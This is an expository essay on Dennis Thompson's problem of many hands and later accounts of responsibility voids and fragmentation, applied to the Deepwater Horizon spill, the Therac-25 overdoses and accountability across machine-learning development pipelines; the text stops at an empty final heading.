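# The problem of many hands and diffuse responsibility in AI development

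## Thompson's problem of many hands and the excuses officials give

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. When a bank collapses or a spy agency misses a warning, anyone looking for the culprit finds dozens of employees who each did a small part of the work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), while writing about government. Other scholars have since applied the idea to engineering, healthcare and computing. The problem also arises with AI systems, because many people at several companies build them.

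Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, asked whether anyone can still identify which official is morally responsible for what a government does when many officials shape each decision in many ways. Philosophers writing about public life had mostly passed over this question. They wrote about what Thompson called a "lonely leader", who gathers the information and carries out the decision unaided. But a moral principle has to apply to somebody, and in a modern ministry it is hard to work out who.

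### What responsibility requires

Thompson drew his conditions for responsibility from ideas that many moral theories share. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) states that a person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as something the person did or failed to do was a cause of it (the causal criterion) and the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* illustrates the second criterion with a man who takes a colleague's lunch. He normally deserves blame, but blame seems out of place if a bully forced him to do it or if he reasonably mistook the lunch for his own. A person either meets the causal criterion or does not, but responsibility still comes in degrees because knowledge and freedom do.

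All this concerns backward-looking responsibility, which is responsibility for something that has already happened and may bring blame or a duty to compensate. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen, like the duty a safety inspector has before any accident. Accountability is the obligation to answer to others for one's actions and face their judgement. Liability, the obligation to compensate for harm, can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argued that responsibility and accountability need to correspond, because penalties are less likely to work on people who cannot reasonably believe the failure was theirs.

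### Blaming the top and blaming everybody

The hierarchical answer to the problem is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of command. This is simple, but it often blames someone who could not have prevented what a subordinate did, and just as often it holds nobody responsible. In 1980 Thompson described the ritual in which a leader says "I accept full responsibility", looks courageous for saying so, and thereby cuts off inquiry into what the other officials did. Thompson observed in 2014 that leaders who perform this ritual typically suffer few consequences, at least in politics.

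The collective answer is to blame every member equally, or to blame only the organisation. This has real attractions. Nobody singles out an innocent clerk, and the organisation usually has the most money to compensate victims and the most power to reform itself. Thompson's objection is that it erases distinctions people rightly draw. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book on political ethics, lists several of them: an official who fought a policy is less responsible than one who pushed it, and an official with more knowledge, access or resources is more responsible than one with less. Nor does the collective answer get away from individuals, since it is individual members who feel the penalties and individual officials who must carry out the reforms. Thompson has no quarrel with fining organisations or suing them. The quarrel is with stopping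 there. (Whether a group can be responsible when none of its members is remains a separate dispute.)

Thompson's own answer is personal responsibility, which means applying the two criteria to each official and scrutinising the excuses. The causal criterion is easy to meet. An act counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, a test that Dobel reports Thompson called "deliberately weak". Someone who meets it is one causal factor among many. Calling that person an important cause requires a further judgement about what others were entitled to expect. An oil executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the rig's crew and still be among its most important causes if the executive's failure was a dereliction of duty.

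### "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have"

Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. It is more common in organisations than in private life because officials are replaceable, which makes the excuse more often true. The version used by AI companies is that a rival would build the system anyway. Thompson's 2017 chapter argues against the excuse, and the argument can be set out in steps.

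1. Official A did something harmful and pleads that B would have done it if A had refused.
2. The plea clears A by pointing to B as the person who would then have been responsible.
3. B, in the same position, could point to C, or back to A.
4. If the plea is valid for A, it is therefore valid for each replacement in turn.
5. So if the plea is valid, nobody is responsible for a harmful thing that somebody did.

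The excuse that someone else would have done it leaves no one to blame even when A has only one possible replacement, B. The excuse clears A, and B never acted. Thompson treats this result as a reason to reject the excuse. A sceptic could instead accept that sometimes nobody is responsible, so Thompson's argument needs a better account of causation to support it.

Thompson takes that account from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one act was enough to bring it about. If two managers each send an order to shut off an alarm, and either order would do, then neither order was necessary and neither counts as a cause under the simple test. Under the modified test, an act is a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Both managers are therefore causes, since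 each one's order would have been necessary without the other's. The test also handles the replacement who only stands by, since A's act becomes necessary once B's readiness is set aside. Committee votes require an addition to the test. When seven of nine members vote for a harmful policy and five votes suffice, no single vote is enough by itself. In a note, Thompson allows that a cause may be a necessary element in some set of conditions generally connected with the harm, and each of the seven votes is a necessary part of some set of five.

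Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Perhaps nobody counts as a cause of "the environmental harm from the oil spill" on a strict test, but quite a few people may count as causes of the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

The plea "someone else would have done worse" sounds like the excuse from alternative cause, but it is a justification. An excuse denies responsibility, whereas a person who offers a justification accepts responsibility and argues that the act was right in the circumstances. The excuse from alternative cause assumes the outcome would have been the same whoever held the post, while this justification depends on the outcome having been better because this person held it. Thompson's 1980 paper cites Saul Friedländer's biography of Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who helped carry out the Holocaust and was also among the first to try to tell the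 outside world about it. Gerstein said he had joined the Nazi regime to save Jews, according to History Collection's *SS Officer Kurt Gerstein's Dramatic Trial Confessions*. According to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he died in his prison cell in July 1945, officially by suicide, which cut short the inquiry into his conduct.

Claims like Gerstein's need evidence that a replacement would have done more harm, and that the person who stayed used the post to do less. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban (2022) follows two lawyers who kept their jobs in the Third Reich and could both claim to have softened its policies. Luban warns that staying can also dull an official's own sense of wrong and help dull that of colleagues.

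### "It was not my job" and "I only gave advice"

Nobody can be culpable for every policy he or she might have influenced, so Thompson accepts "it's not my job" as an appropriate excuse most of the time. Dobel retells Thompson's example of a case where the excuse fails. George Ball's official duties in the Johnson administration covered Western Europe, yet he became the leading internal opponent of escalating the Vietnam War. Asked later why he had not resigned after failing to prevent the escalation, Ball answered that Vietnam was not his job. But President Johnson had made him a special adviser on Vietnam, and Ball took pride in the role. Thompson adds that officials may have duties beyond their job description when the stakes are high or when others are neglecting their duties.

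Dobel warns that a wide sense of personal duty needs public scrutiny to keep it in check. The officials behind the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, Oliver North above all, also went far beyond their jobs out of conviction, and they deceived Congress while doing so.

Advisers seem to have a stronger excuse, because someone else freely decides whether to act on their advice. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, examines three grounds for excusing them: that they did not cause the outcome, that they did not intend it, and that their role was merely to advise. In Thompson's view, each ground wrongly treats one feature of the relationship as the whole test, so none is sufficient, though each contributes something once modified. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends a bolder thesis that many readers will find either implausible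 or trivial. Blomberg argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for someone else's free act, though perhaps not the only one to blame, if they intentionally created the conditions for the act in a way that causes it. This would apply to an adviser who steers a minister towards a harmful choice, but not to one whose honest memo the minister misread.

### "I didn't know" and "I had no choice"

Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. It is deliberate when a leader arranges it so as to be able to deny things later. Negligence is harder to judge, and Thompson would set the standard partly by how much the outcome matters to society and how well the threat of blame deters. The excuse fails if an executive should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, as they are when everyone has strong incentives to finish quickly. The executive need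 not have foreseen that a particular drilling crew would skip a particular procedure. Some faults recur so regularly in organisations that any competent manager should expect them.

"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Officials who say it usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who in a storm must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but a fair judgement of him must take his options into account. Perhaps American regulators had to allow the added risks of deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to make the companies spend proportionately more on safety.

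Officials who face only bad options are sometimes partly responsible for their situation because of what they did in an earlier office. In Dobel's account of Thompson's argument, New York's mayor Abe Beame did not deserve blame for the harsh measures he took to control the fiscal crisis he inherited. But he had earlier served as the city's controller and budget director, and he carried a great share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis.

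### What is left over

Applying the criteria carefully identifies many more responsible individuals than the bare statement of the problem suggests, but still not enough. Thompson conceded in 2014, and again in 2017, that even after every official has taken the blame due for his or her own mistakes, the enormity of a disaster can exceed the sum of what the individuals did. "Sum" is a loose word here, because Thompson offers no common scale for weighing fault against damage, but his point still holds. A fair penalty for skipping a test may be modest, even when the skipped test helped to ruin a coastline.

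Thompson responds by shifting attention from the outcome to design responsibility, which is responsibility for how an organisation is structured. People who knew about a dangerous structure and had the power to change it may be responsible for the harm that follows, even if it is large-scale. But looking for these people after the fact raises the problem of many hands again, because structures grow out of many decisions over many years. Some of the designers have left, and others lacked either knowledge of the defect or the power to fix it.

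Thompson therefore makes design responsibility mainly forward-looking. Investigators first separate the structural defects from the individual errors. The organisation, or the government above it, then gives named overseers the duty to monitor the structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many hands produce the next disaster. The overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, just as the volitional criterion requires that a person not act under compulsion or in ignorance. These two requirements conflict because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it.

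An investigation has to identify what individuals did, even when nobody wants to punish them. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and its report described a "failure of imagination" and information that "was not shared". A reformer cannot tell from such phrases which office to redesign.

### The Gulf oil spill

Thompson's best worked case is the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010 a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. A seven-member national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. As Thompson summarises the findings, managers approved pipes and casings that were riskier than those BP's own standards required. Halliburton's cementing procedure had known flaws, supervisors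 ignored warnings about key equipment, and Transocean skipped a certification that might have caught the problems. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge of it.

A design flaw underlay these errors. The main regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was responsible for both promoting and policing offshore drilling. It also collected the government's lease revenue, according to AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)*. Some of its top officials were far too close to the industry, but Thompson argues that promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even in an honest agency. The government split the agency into three. The commission also proposed a citizens' advisory council, which would have brought in people who do not share the industry's view of drilling.

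Thompson's remedy adds overseers to a problem caused by having too many hands. He grants the irony but answers that the overseers' only task is oversight and that they have no interest that conflicts with it. This answer is fair for bodies that work side by side with separate duties, but weaker for overseers stacked above other overseers, because each layer tends to repeat the work of the one below and someone must then watch the top layer. Thompson would limit that risk by giving the higher body a narrower task. For example, one proposal after the financial crisis would have had an independent board choose which agency rates a new bond, without reviewing the ratings.

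The answer also depends on the overseers staying independent, and later governments can undo a design. In July 2026 the US Interior Department finished merging the two bureaus that managed offshore oil, gas and mining. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported objections from Democrats and environmentalists that this reversed key reforms made after the spill. Top lawmakers had already warned that the merger could weaken federal oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Within days of the merger, the new Marine Minerals Administration was advancing its first sale of seabed leases for critical minerals (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). In late August, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that the agency's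 acting director, Matt Giacona, was about to join Halliburton, which had cemented BP's well. Thompson's example of how overseers lose their independence was regulators who hope for jobs in the industry, though Giacona's move doesn't prove anything about the decisions he made in office.

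## When a group is responsible and none of its members is

Thompson's criteria usually identify at least a few responsible officials, but they may sometimes identify nobody. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart built their analysis around such cases in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). They define the problem as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible for it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that they have a practical aim, which is to avoid ending up with only the group to hold responsible.

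This version of the problem is narrower than Thompson's. Thompson worried that the responsible people are hard to identify, whereas here no individual is responsible, and there must also be a group that can bear the responsibility. Without the requirement for such a group, the problem is a responsibility void, in which people jointly produce an outcome and none of them is responsible for it.

In a 2012 paper that used climate change as its example, the same team had instead defined the problem as a morally problematic gap in how responsibility is distributed. Whether a gap is problematic depends on the reason for distributing responsibility.

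The two definitions can disagree about climate change. If no individual is responsible for global warming, and the world's emitters are too scattered to be responsible as a group, the 2015 definition does not apply, however bad the warming gets. The 2012 definition may still apply, because if we distribute responsibility to get emissions cut, it is a serious problem that nobody has a duty to cut them. If instead humanity as a whole is to blame but each person has a good excuse, the 2015 definition applies. But if the purpose of blame is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, the gap may be harmless under the 2012 definition, because no wrongdoer has escaped blame.

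The 2012 paper includes the remark that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change". An essay in E-International Relations objects that this line of thought leads to paralysis. The objection would be fair if the remark did not include "in some sense". Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, cite the same paper for the view that individuals have some responsibilities, such as ensuring that countries reach agreements to limit the damage. They find the idea that each person is responsible for the whole of excessive climate change eccentric.

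### Five senses of responsibility

The book distinguishes five senses of responsibility. Obligation and virtue are forward-looking, and accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking. Obligation is the kind of duty a safety inspector has. Virtue is a character trait, and a person who has it takes on obligations willingly and uses judgement when they conflict.

Blameworthiness is the most demanding of these. To deserve blame, a person must meet Thompson's causal and volitional criteria, be capable of moral agency and have done something wrong.

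Holding someone accountable requires less than blaming them. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who slaps another person in the middle of a conversation. The victim can fairly demand an explanation, since it is reasonable to suspect the slap was under the other person's control. If a seizure caused the slap, blaming the person would be wrong, but the demand was still appropriate. Liability is more disputed. Hart thought moral liability presupposes blame, while Honoré thought causing the harm can sometimes be enough. On Honoré's view, the person who had the seizure may still have to call a doctor.

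Because the conditions differ, the problem of many hands can arise in one sense and not in another. An online course at Delft University of Technology describes four people connected with a new fire-resistant material. A studies its atomic properties in a laboratory, B uses it to design an outfit for firefighters, C directs the fire brigade and hired B, and D cleans the outfits. The material turns out to cause cancer under certain conditions.

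To extend the example, suppose that a hot wash creates those conditions and D falls ill. A knew that the material was unstable in heat and D knew how hot the wash was, but neither had any reason to talk to the other. Then no individual had the knowledge that blame requires, although the four had it between them. If they count as a group that should have pooled its knowledge, the group is blameworthy but none of its members is.

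Accountability is easier to assign, since D can fairly ask C how the brigade came to approve the outfits. On Honoré's view, B may also be liable, because B's design helped to cause the illness. Obligation depends on whether anyone had the job of testing new materials before the brigade used them.

### What counts as a group

These four people may not be a group at all. The book describes three kinds of collective. The first is an organised group, such as a company or ministry. The second is people acting jointly, as when neighbours carry a piano upstairs. They share a collective aim, which means each has in mind something they can only achieve together. The third, an occasional collection, has no such aim, but one could reasonably expect its members to organise themselves to prevent a harm or do some good. The book's case study of this kind is a manure processing plant in the Netherlands,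 which involved individual farmers, agricultural organisations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community.

The world's emitters are at best an occasional collection, and so are the four people in the firefighting case. The scheme is weakest here, because an occasional collection has no means of making a decision. Blaming it seems to amount to blaming individuals for not having organised.

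Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, explains collective responsibility through the agency of individuals. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that a group can be responsible for harm when its members are not, and that the group must then be an agent in its own right. The book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews tries to avoid this dispute by referring to collective aims, which exist in individual minds, instead of collective intentions. The reviewer was not satisfied, because the book also allows that the content of such an aim may be "irreducibly collective", a phrase with both a trivial reading and a much stronger one.

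### Pettit's committee

The best-known argument that groups can be responsible when their members are not comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, set out Pettit's example to test it. Three co-workers must decide whether the workforce should give up some pay to buy a safety device. The rules require them to vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable, rather than on the purchase itself. The purchase goes ahead if all three answers are yes.

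| Member | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Own view of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Goes ahead |

The workers lose pay although every member of the committee opposed it. Pettit imagines the workers' spouses looking for someone to blame. Each member can reply that they opposed the pay cut and could not have foreseen what the voting procedure would produce. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group. If nobody could blame the group either, people would have an incentive to set up committees that serve their own interests and leave nobody responsible for the harm.

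### Two factories and a river

A responsibility void can also result from a strict view of what an individual must have been able to do to be responsible. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) start from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the person had a course of action that would have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever anyone else did.

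Two factories, A and B, stand on a river, and 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If A has stored 20 kg and B has stored 10 kg, and both dump it all, only A is responsible, because only A could have guaranteed that the fish lived by holding back. If each has stored 10 kg and both dump it, both are responsible, since either could have saved the fish. But if each has stored 20 kg and they decide at the same time to dump it, neither is responsible, because the other's 20 kg was enough to kill the fish. So the more pollutant the two factories have stored, the easier it is for both to escape responsibility.

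Part of the responsibility void disappears if A decides first and B knows what A chose. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have ensured that the fish survived. If A dumps, still nobody is responsible, because B can no longer save the fish and A could not have guaranteed that B would hold back.

Jiang and Naumov then ask whether anyone could have made sure that, if the fish died, somebody would be responsible. A could have, by holding back and leaving the matter to B. So A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which is second-order responsibility. They illustrate it with an academic conference where a paper goes unreviewed. Normally the reviewer who had the paper is at fault. But if the chair never gave it to a reviewer, the chair is responsible for there being nobody to blame.

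If three factories hold 20 kg each and decide in turn, it may take third-order responsibility to find a responsible factory. Jiang and Naumov proved that if each of *n* parties acts once, in a known sequence, and the outcome is a violation, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*. Checking in advance that a given order is enough can be very hard. For order *d*, the problem is complete for Π₂d₊₁, one of a series of problem classes that computer scientists believe get harder as the subscript increases.

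This is useful to anyone designing a procedure. Right-of-way rules on the road work in a similar way, since they settle which driver must wait for the other and therefore who is responsible for a crash. As an account of who killed the fish it is less convincing. When both factories dump 20 kg, A is responsible at the second order and B is not responsible at any order, although B poured the same lethal load into the same river. Being responsible for the lack of a culprit is also a different charge from being the culprit. (Jiang and Naumov call a void a "responsibility gap", a term that many writers keep for harm done by unpredictable machines.)

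### A weaker test of control

Braham and van Hees argued in 2009 that claims that nobody is responsible for a joint outcome are too quick, because the people who make them have not done the proper formal analysis. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome on three conditions:

1. The person is an autonomous agent, able to plan and to tell right from wrong.
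2. What the person did was a cause of that feature, meaning a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce it.
3. The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

The second condition is the one that Thompson used for committee votes. The third is decisive because it doesn't require an alternative that would have prevented the outcome, only one that would have given the person a better chance of not being one of its causes. These conditions leave no responsibility void in the case of the two factories with 20 kg each if both loads reach the river together, because each load is enough to kill the fish and each factory could have kept its own load out of the water. The excuse that the other factory would have killed the fish anyway fails, much as Thompson thought it should.

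Van de Poel has moved in the same direction. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people each pour some of a substance into a lake without knowing about the others. Any two of the three amounts would poison the lake, so no single person could have prevented the poisoning by holding back. A leading theory of control requires a person's action to make a difference to the outcome, which would mean that none of the three is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand think this is wrong and suggest requiring only that the action would make a difference in at least one possible scenario, though they admit that this may be too weak.

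Pettit's committee is a harder test. Each member's votes helped to cause the pay cut. All three questions passed by a single vote, so A could have stopped the purchase alone by voting that the danger was not serious. Any member could have avoided contributing by voting no on everything, but that would have meant voting against their own beliefs. Braham and van Hees concluded in 2009 that all three members are responsible if this was a reasonable alternative, and that otherwise Pettit is right that nobody is. They thought insincere voting harder to defend when experts are judging facts than when people disagree about values or interests. In the later paper, they treat it as reasonable and side against Pettit.

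We can take their distinction between facts and values further than they do. Whether the danger is serious and whether the device works are questions of fact, while what counts as a bearable loss depends more on values. If members may vote tactically only on the bearable loss, B and C could have voted no on that question and made themselves less likely to contribute. A had already voted no on it, and both of A's yes votes were on questions of fact. So B and C are responsible and A is not, which seems about right, since A was the one who agreed with the spouses.

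The philosopher Frank Hindriks argued, against Pettit, that individuals can be answerable for their mistaken beliefs. On that view, if the loss really was unbearable, B and C could be responsible for wrongly judging it bearable. Whoever chose to split the decision into three votes might also be responsible. Members could plead ignorance the first time the procedure misfired, but that excuse would be much weaker if it happened again.

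### Voids that remain, and fragmented responsibility

Some voids remain under the weaker test. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends have arranged to meet but forgot to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither had a better choice, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet. As a more serious case, Braham and van Hees cite an account of sharecropping in India in which a failure to coordinate helps to keep people poor. They had earlier argued that voids are unlikely in committees, but they now concede that this argument is not very convincing elsewhere.

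Responsibility for large-scale harms such as global warming is harder to settle. Braham and van Hees model these harms as a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing more animals and together they ruin the pasture. They find every herder responsible if each one's grazing helped cause the ruin and each could reasonably have cut back enough to stop being a cause. Keeping all the animals at home does not count as reasonable if the herder's family would starve. The second condition is hard to apply to the climate. A driver who halves her mileage still emits something, and it is unclear how much she would have to give up to stop contributing to the warming. If the condition holds, individuals are responsible and the 2015 definition of the problem of many hands does not apply, but if it fails, there may be a real responsibility void.

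Where voids disappear, responsibility is often fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with an economics department choosing among three candidates. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, and Charlie is an econometrician. The chair breaks a three-way tie by voting for Ben. A committee member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for the new colleague's field. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

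Braham and van Hees proved that any decision procedure that never produces a void and never fragments responsibility has a dictator, a single person who can force any outcome. Every procedure without a dictator will therefore produce a void or fragment responsibility for some combination of choices and beliefs, though not necessarily in every decision. Under the theorem, people can be responsible for almost any feature of an outcome, even a candidate's baldness, but Braham and van Hees doubt that the problem is confined to trivial features.

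They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, since a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility after a disaster like the gas leak at Bhopal. But under fragmentation, victims who want compensation must argue about how much each feature matters, and people who want to avoid paying can dispute every answer. On this account, people can also be responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. For example, it makes people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in 2000 partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have voted for Al Gore, even though most of them were politically far from Bush.

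### Sharing out responsibility in advance

The book's own remedies aim to prevent the problem. One is to build institutions that foster responsibility as a virtue. That virtue requires care, moral imagination and practical wisdom, so professional schools would have to select and train people for these qualities as well as for technical skill. In the firefighting case, a researcher with these qualities might have asked how the brigade planned to clean its outfits. But an institution cannot rely on everyone to look beyond their job description, and those who don't often have a fair excuse.

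The other remedy is to have the people concerned help develop a procedure for distributing responsibilities. The book draws on two ideas from the political philosopher John Rawls. In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In an overlapping consensus, people with different moral outlooks accept the same arrangement, each for their own reasons. Taking part is meant to make people reflect on both their judgements and their theories, and then agree on what counts as a fair distribution.

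The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral views will agree on how to distribute responsibility fairly. A consequentialist, who judges by results, may want to give a duty to whoever can carry it out at least cost, while someone else may want to give it to whoever created the risk. If they disagree about what makes a distribution fair, it is unclear why they should agree on which distributions are fair. Their views may not overlap at all, or may not overlap on the question at hand. The two principles can pick out the same party, as when the laboratory that invented a material created the risk and can also test the material most cheaply. But when the party that created the risk can't afford to control it, the principles assign the duty to different parties, and a procedure that depends on consensus may leave it with no one.

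## Many hands in software and in the making of AI

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum used the case to argue that computers were eroding accountability, since computerised systems were causing more and more harm and too often nobody took responsibility for it.

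Nissenbaum took two conditions for blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The person's action must have caused the harm, or been a significant cause among several, and it must have been faulty. These conditions resemble Thompson's causal and volitional criteria, but Nissenbaum explicitly says that fault includes negligence and recklessness as well as intent.

### The Therac-25

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed them from lawsuits and regulators' files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built its earlier machines with hardware interlocks, physical safeguards against unsafe operation. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection. A single programmer wrote that software over several years and reused routines from the earlier machines. Investigators later found a related bug in one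 of those machines, the Therac-20, but the interlocks had kept the bug from injuring anyone.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the figure. When a patient in Georgia told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. AECL told hospitals in Washington state and Texas the same thing in early 1986, and added that no other incidents had occurred. By then the company knew of an overdose in Ontario, and the patient in Georgia had sued. The Texas hospital found no electrical fault, put its machine back into service, and overdosed a second patient four days later.

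The technicians who operated the machines were the most direct cause of the injuries, but people who never met the patients made most of the faulty decisions. Leveson and Turner, who did not want to criticise anyone, wrote that most accidents come from complex interactions, so it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. Nissenbaum objected that people can be to blame even when it is hard to see who they are, and that Leveson and Turner's evidence of poor testing and slow responses was a good place to start looking. The two positions are compatible, because an accident can have a dozen causes and several of them can be somebody's fault. It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly, as Thompson recommended. Dozens of people contributed to the overdoses, but far fewer can have been involved in telling a hospital that there had been no others.

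Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, list four levels at which many hands operate in Nissenbaum's analysis:

1. Organisations make software, and nobody in them is responsible for every decision. At AECL the designers relied on software for safety while the safety analysis ignored software errors.
2. Different groups write different modules, and some modules come from older or outside software. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.
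3. Software systems depend on other software systems, which may be unreliable. A shop's website can fail because of a payment system that another company runs.
4. Hardware and software work together, so it can be hard to tell which of them failed. AECL blamed the Ontario overdose on a faulty microswitch, altered the switch and told users that the machine was now safer. The next overdose came a few months later.

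### Four barriers to accountability

The problem of many hands is one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, and it obscures the causal condition. Calling errors "bugs" obscures the fault condition, because if all large programs have bugs, nobody seems to be at fault for any particular one. Nissenbaum compared two engineering disasters. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed although its builders had followed the best specifications of their day, whereas NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite knowing the limitations of its seals. People who accept all bugs as inevitable treat every software failure like the bridge collapse. AECL's conduct after the first reports looks more like NASA's, since the company had been warned.

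Blaming the computer hides the people who should answer for the harm. A computer can cause harm, as a bullet can, but neither is a moral agent. Ownership without liability is a different barrier, because the owner doesn't have to answer for harm even when it is clear who caused it and who was at fault. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while using licences that put the whole risk on customers. One Apple licence ruled out liability for damage even if Apple had been told that the damage was possible. AECL also claimed proprietary rights in its software design, so Leveson and Turner had to piece together a rough picture of it from the paperwork on the accidents and repairs.

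Nissenbaum's first remedy was to keep accountability separate from liability. Several people can split a compensation bill, and once one of them has paid it the others may owe nothing, but each can still be fully accountable for the harm. She also wanted the profession to adopt a standard of care, including simpler designs, independent audits and good documentation. Anyone who fell short of it would be negligent, and investigators could use it to tell avoidable bugs from unavoidable ones. Her third proposal was strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault and which dairies already bear for spoiled milk. It would apply to defective consumer software and to software with a large impact on society.

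*Opening the sources of accountability*, an article in the journal First Monday, accepts the standard of care but rejects strict liability for software as unjust. It distinguishes ordinary programming errors, which a careful review can catch, from failures caused by omissions in the designers' model of the world. An American missile warning system once mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. Testing the system against its specification could not have revealed the error, because the specification also left out the moon. The article's alternative to strict liability is open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect.

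The moon example is a good reason not to blame the engineers. It is a weaker objection to strict liability, which puts the cost on whoever can best prevent the harm or pay for it, whether or not they were at fault. The objection is stronger when unpaid volunteers who can do neither wrote the software.

### One missed cancer

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. Cooper and colleagues describe the work as a pipeline with different people at each stage. To see how a harm can pass through this pipeline, suppose a model that checks photographs for skin cancer misses a melanoma on a patient with dark skin.

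One team formulated the problem as sorting photographs into "cancer" and "no cancer", with no third answer for doubtful cases. It collected photographs from clinics whose patients were mostly white. A second team chose the type of model, trained many versions with different settings, and selected the one with the highest overall accuracy, 94 per cent. If 5 per cent of the test photographs showed dark skin, a model could reach that figure while getting only 60 per cent of those right, provided it got about 96 per cent of the rest right. A hospital deployed the model, and a third team monitored it. Because the hospital's patients resembled the people in the test photographs, accuracy stayed at 94 per cent and that team saw nothing wrong.

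Any of these teams could have prevented the miss or made it less likely, and each can blame another. The developers also have an excuse that Nissenbaum's programmers had less often. They promised 94 per cent accuracy and delivered it, so they can say that the model is working as specified and that errors are part of machine learning. If the patient replies that an average does not excuse this error, the developers can call it a bug. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can switch back and forth between these two answers. But the margin of error results from people's decisions, including the decision to measure overall accuracy.

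It can also be unclear to whom the developers owe an answer. One patient suffered the harm, but every patient with dark skin faced a higher risk of it.

The second team probably started from a pre-trained model. Large companies release these models, and smaller companies adapt them to their own purposes. A pre-trained image model has already been through its own problem formulation, data collection and selection, usually at another company and for no particular use. So the problem of many hands recurs inside a single component of the product. If the company that released the model was vague about its suitable uses, it may share the blame for the missed melanoma, even though it never intended the model for medicine.

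Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge". They recommend auditing each stage separately, since a test of the finished product can show that something went wrong but not where. In the example, an auditor could count the photographs by skin tone, test the pre-trained model alone, and retrain the final model on a more balanced set to see whether it still misses the cancer. But the auditor needs access, which companies have refused, citing trade secrecy. Even a successful audit mainly settles the causal condition. Whether the people who collected the photographs were at fault depends on what a competent team should have collected, so Cooper and colleagues still want standards of care, as well as strict liability for a range of harms that many hands produce.

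### A map of the AI supply chain

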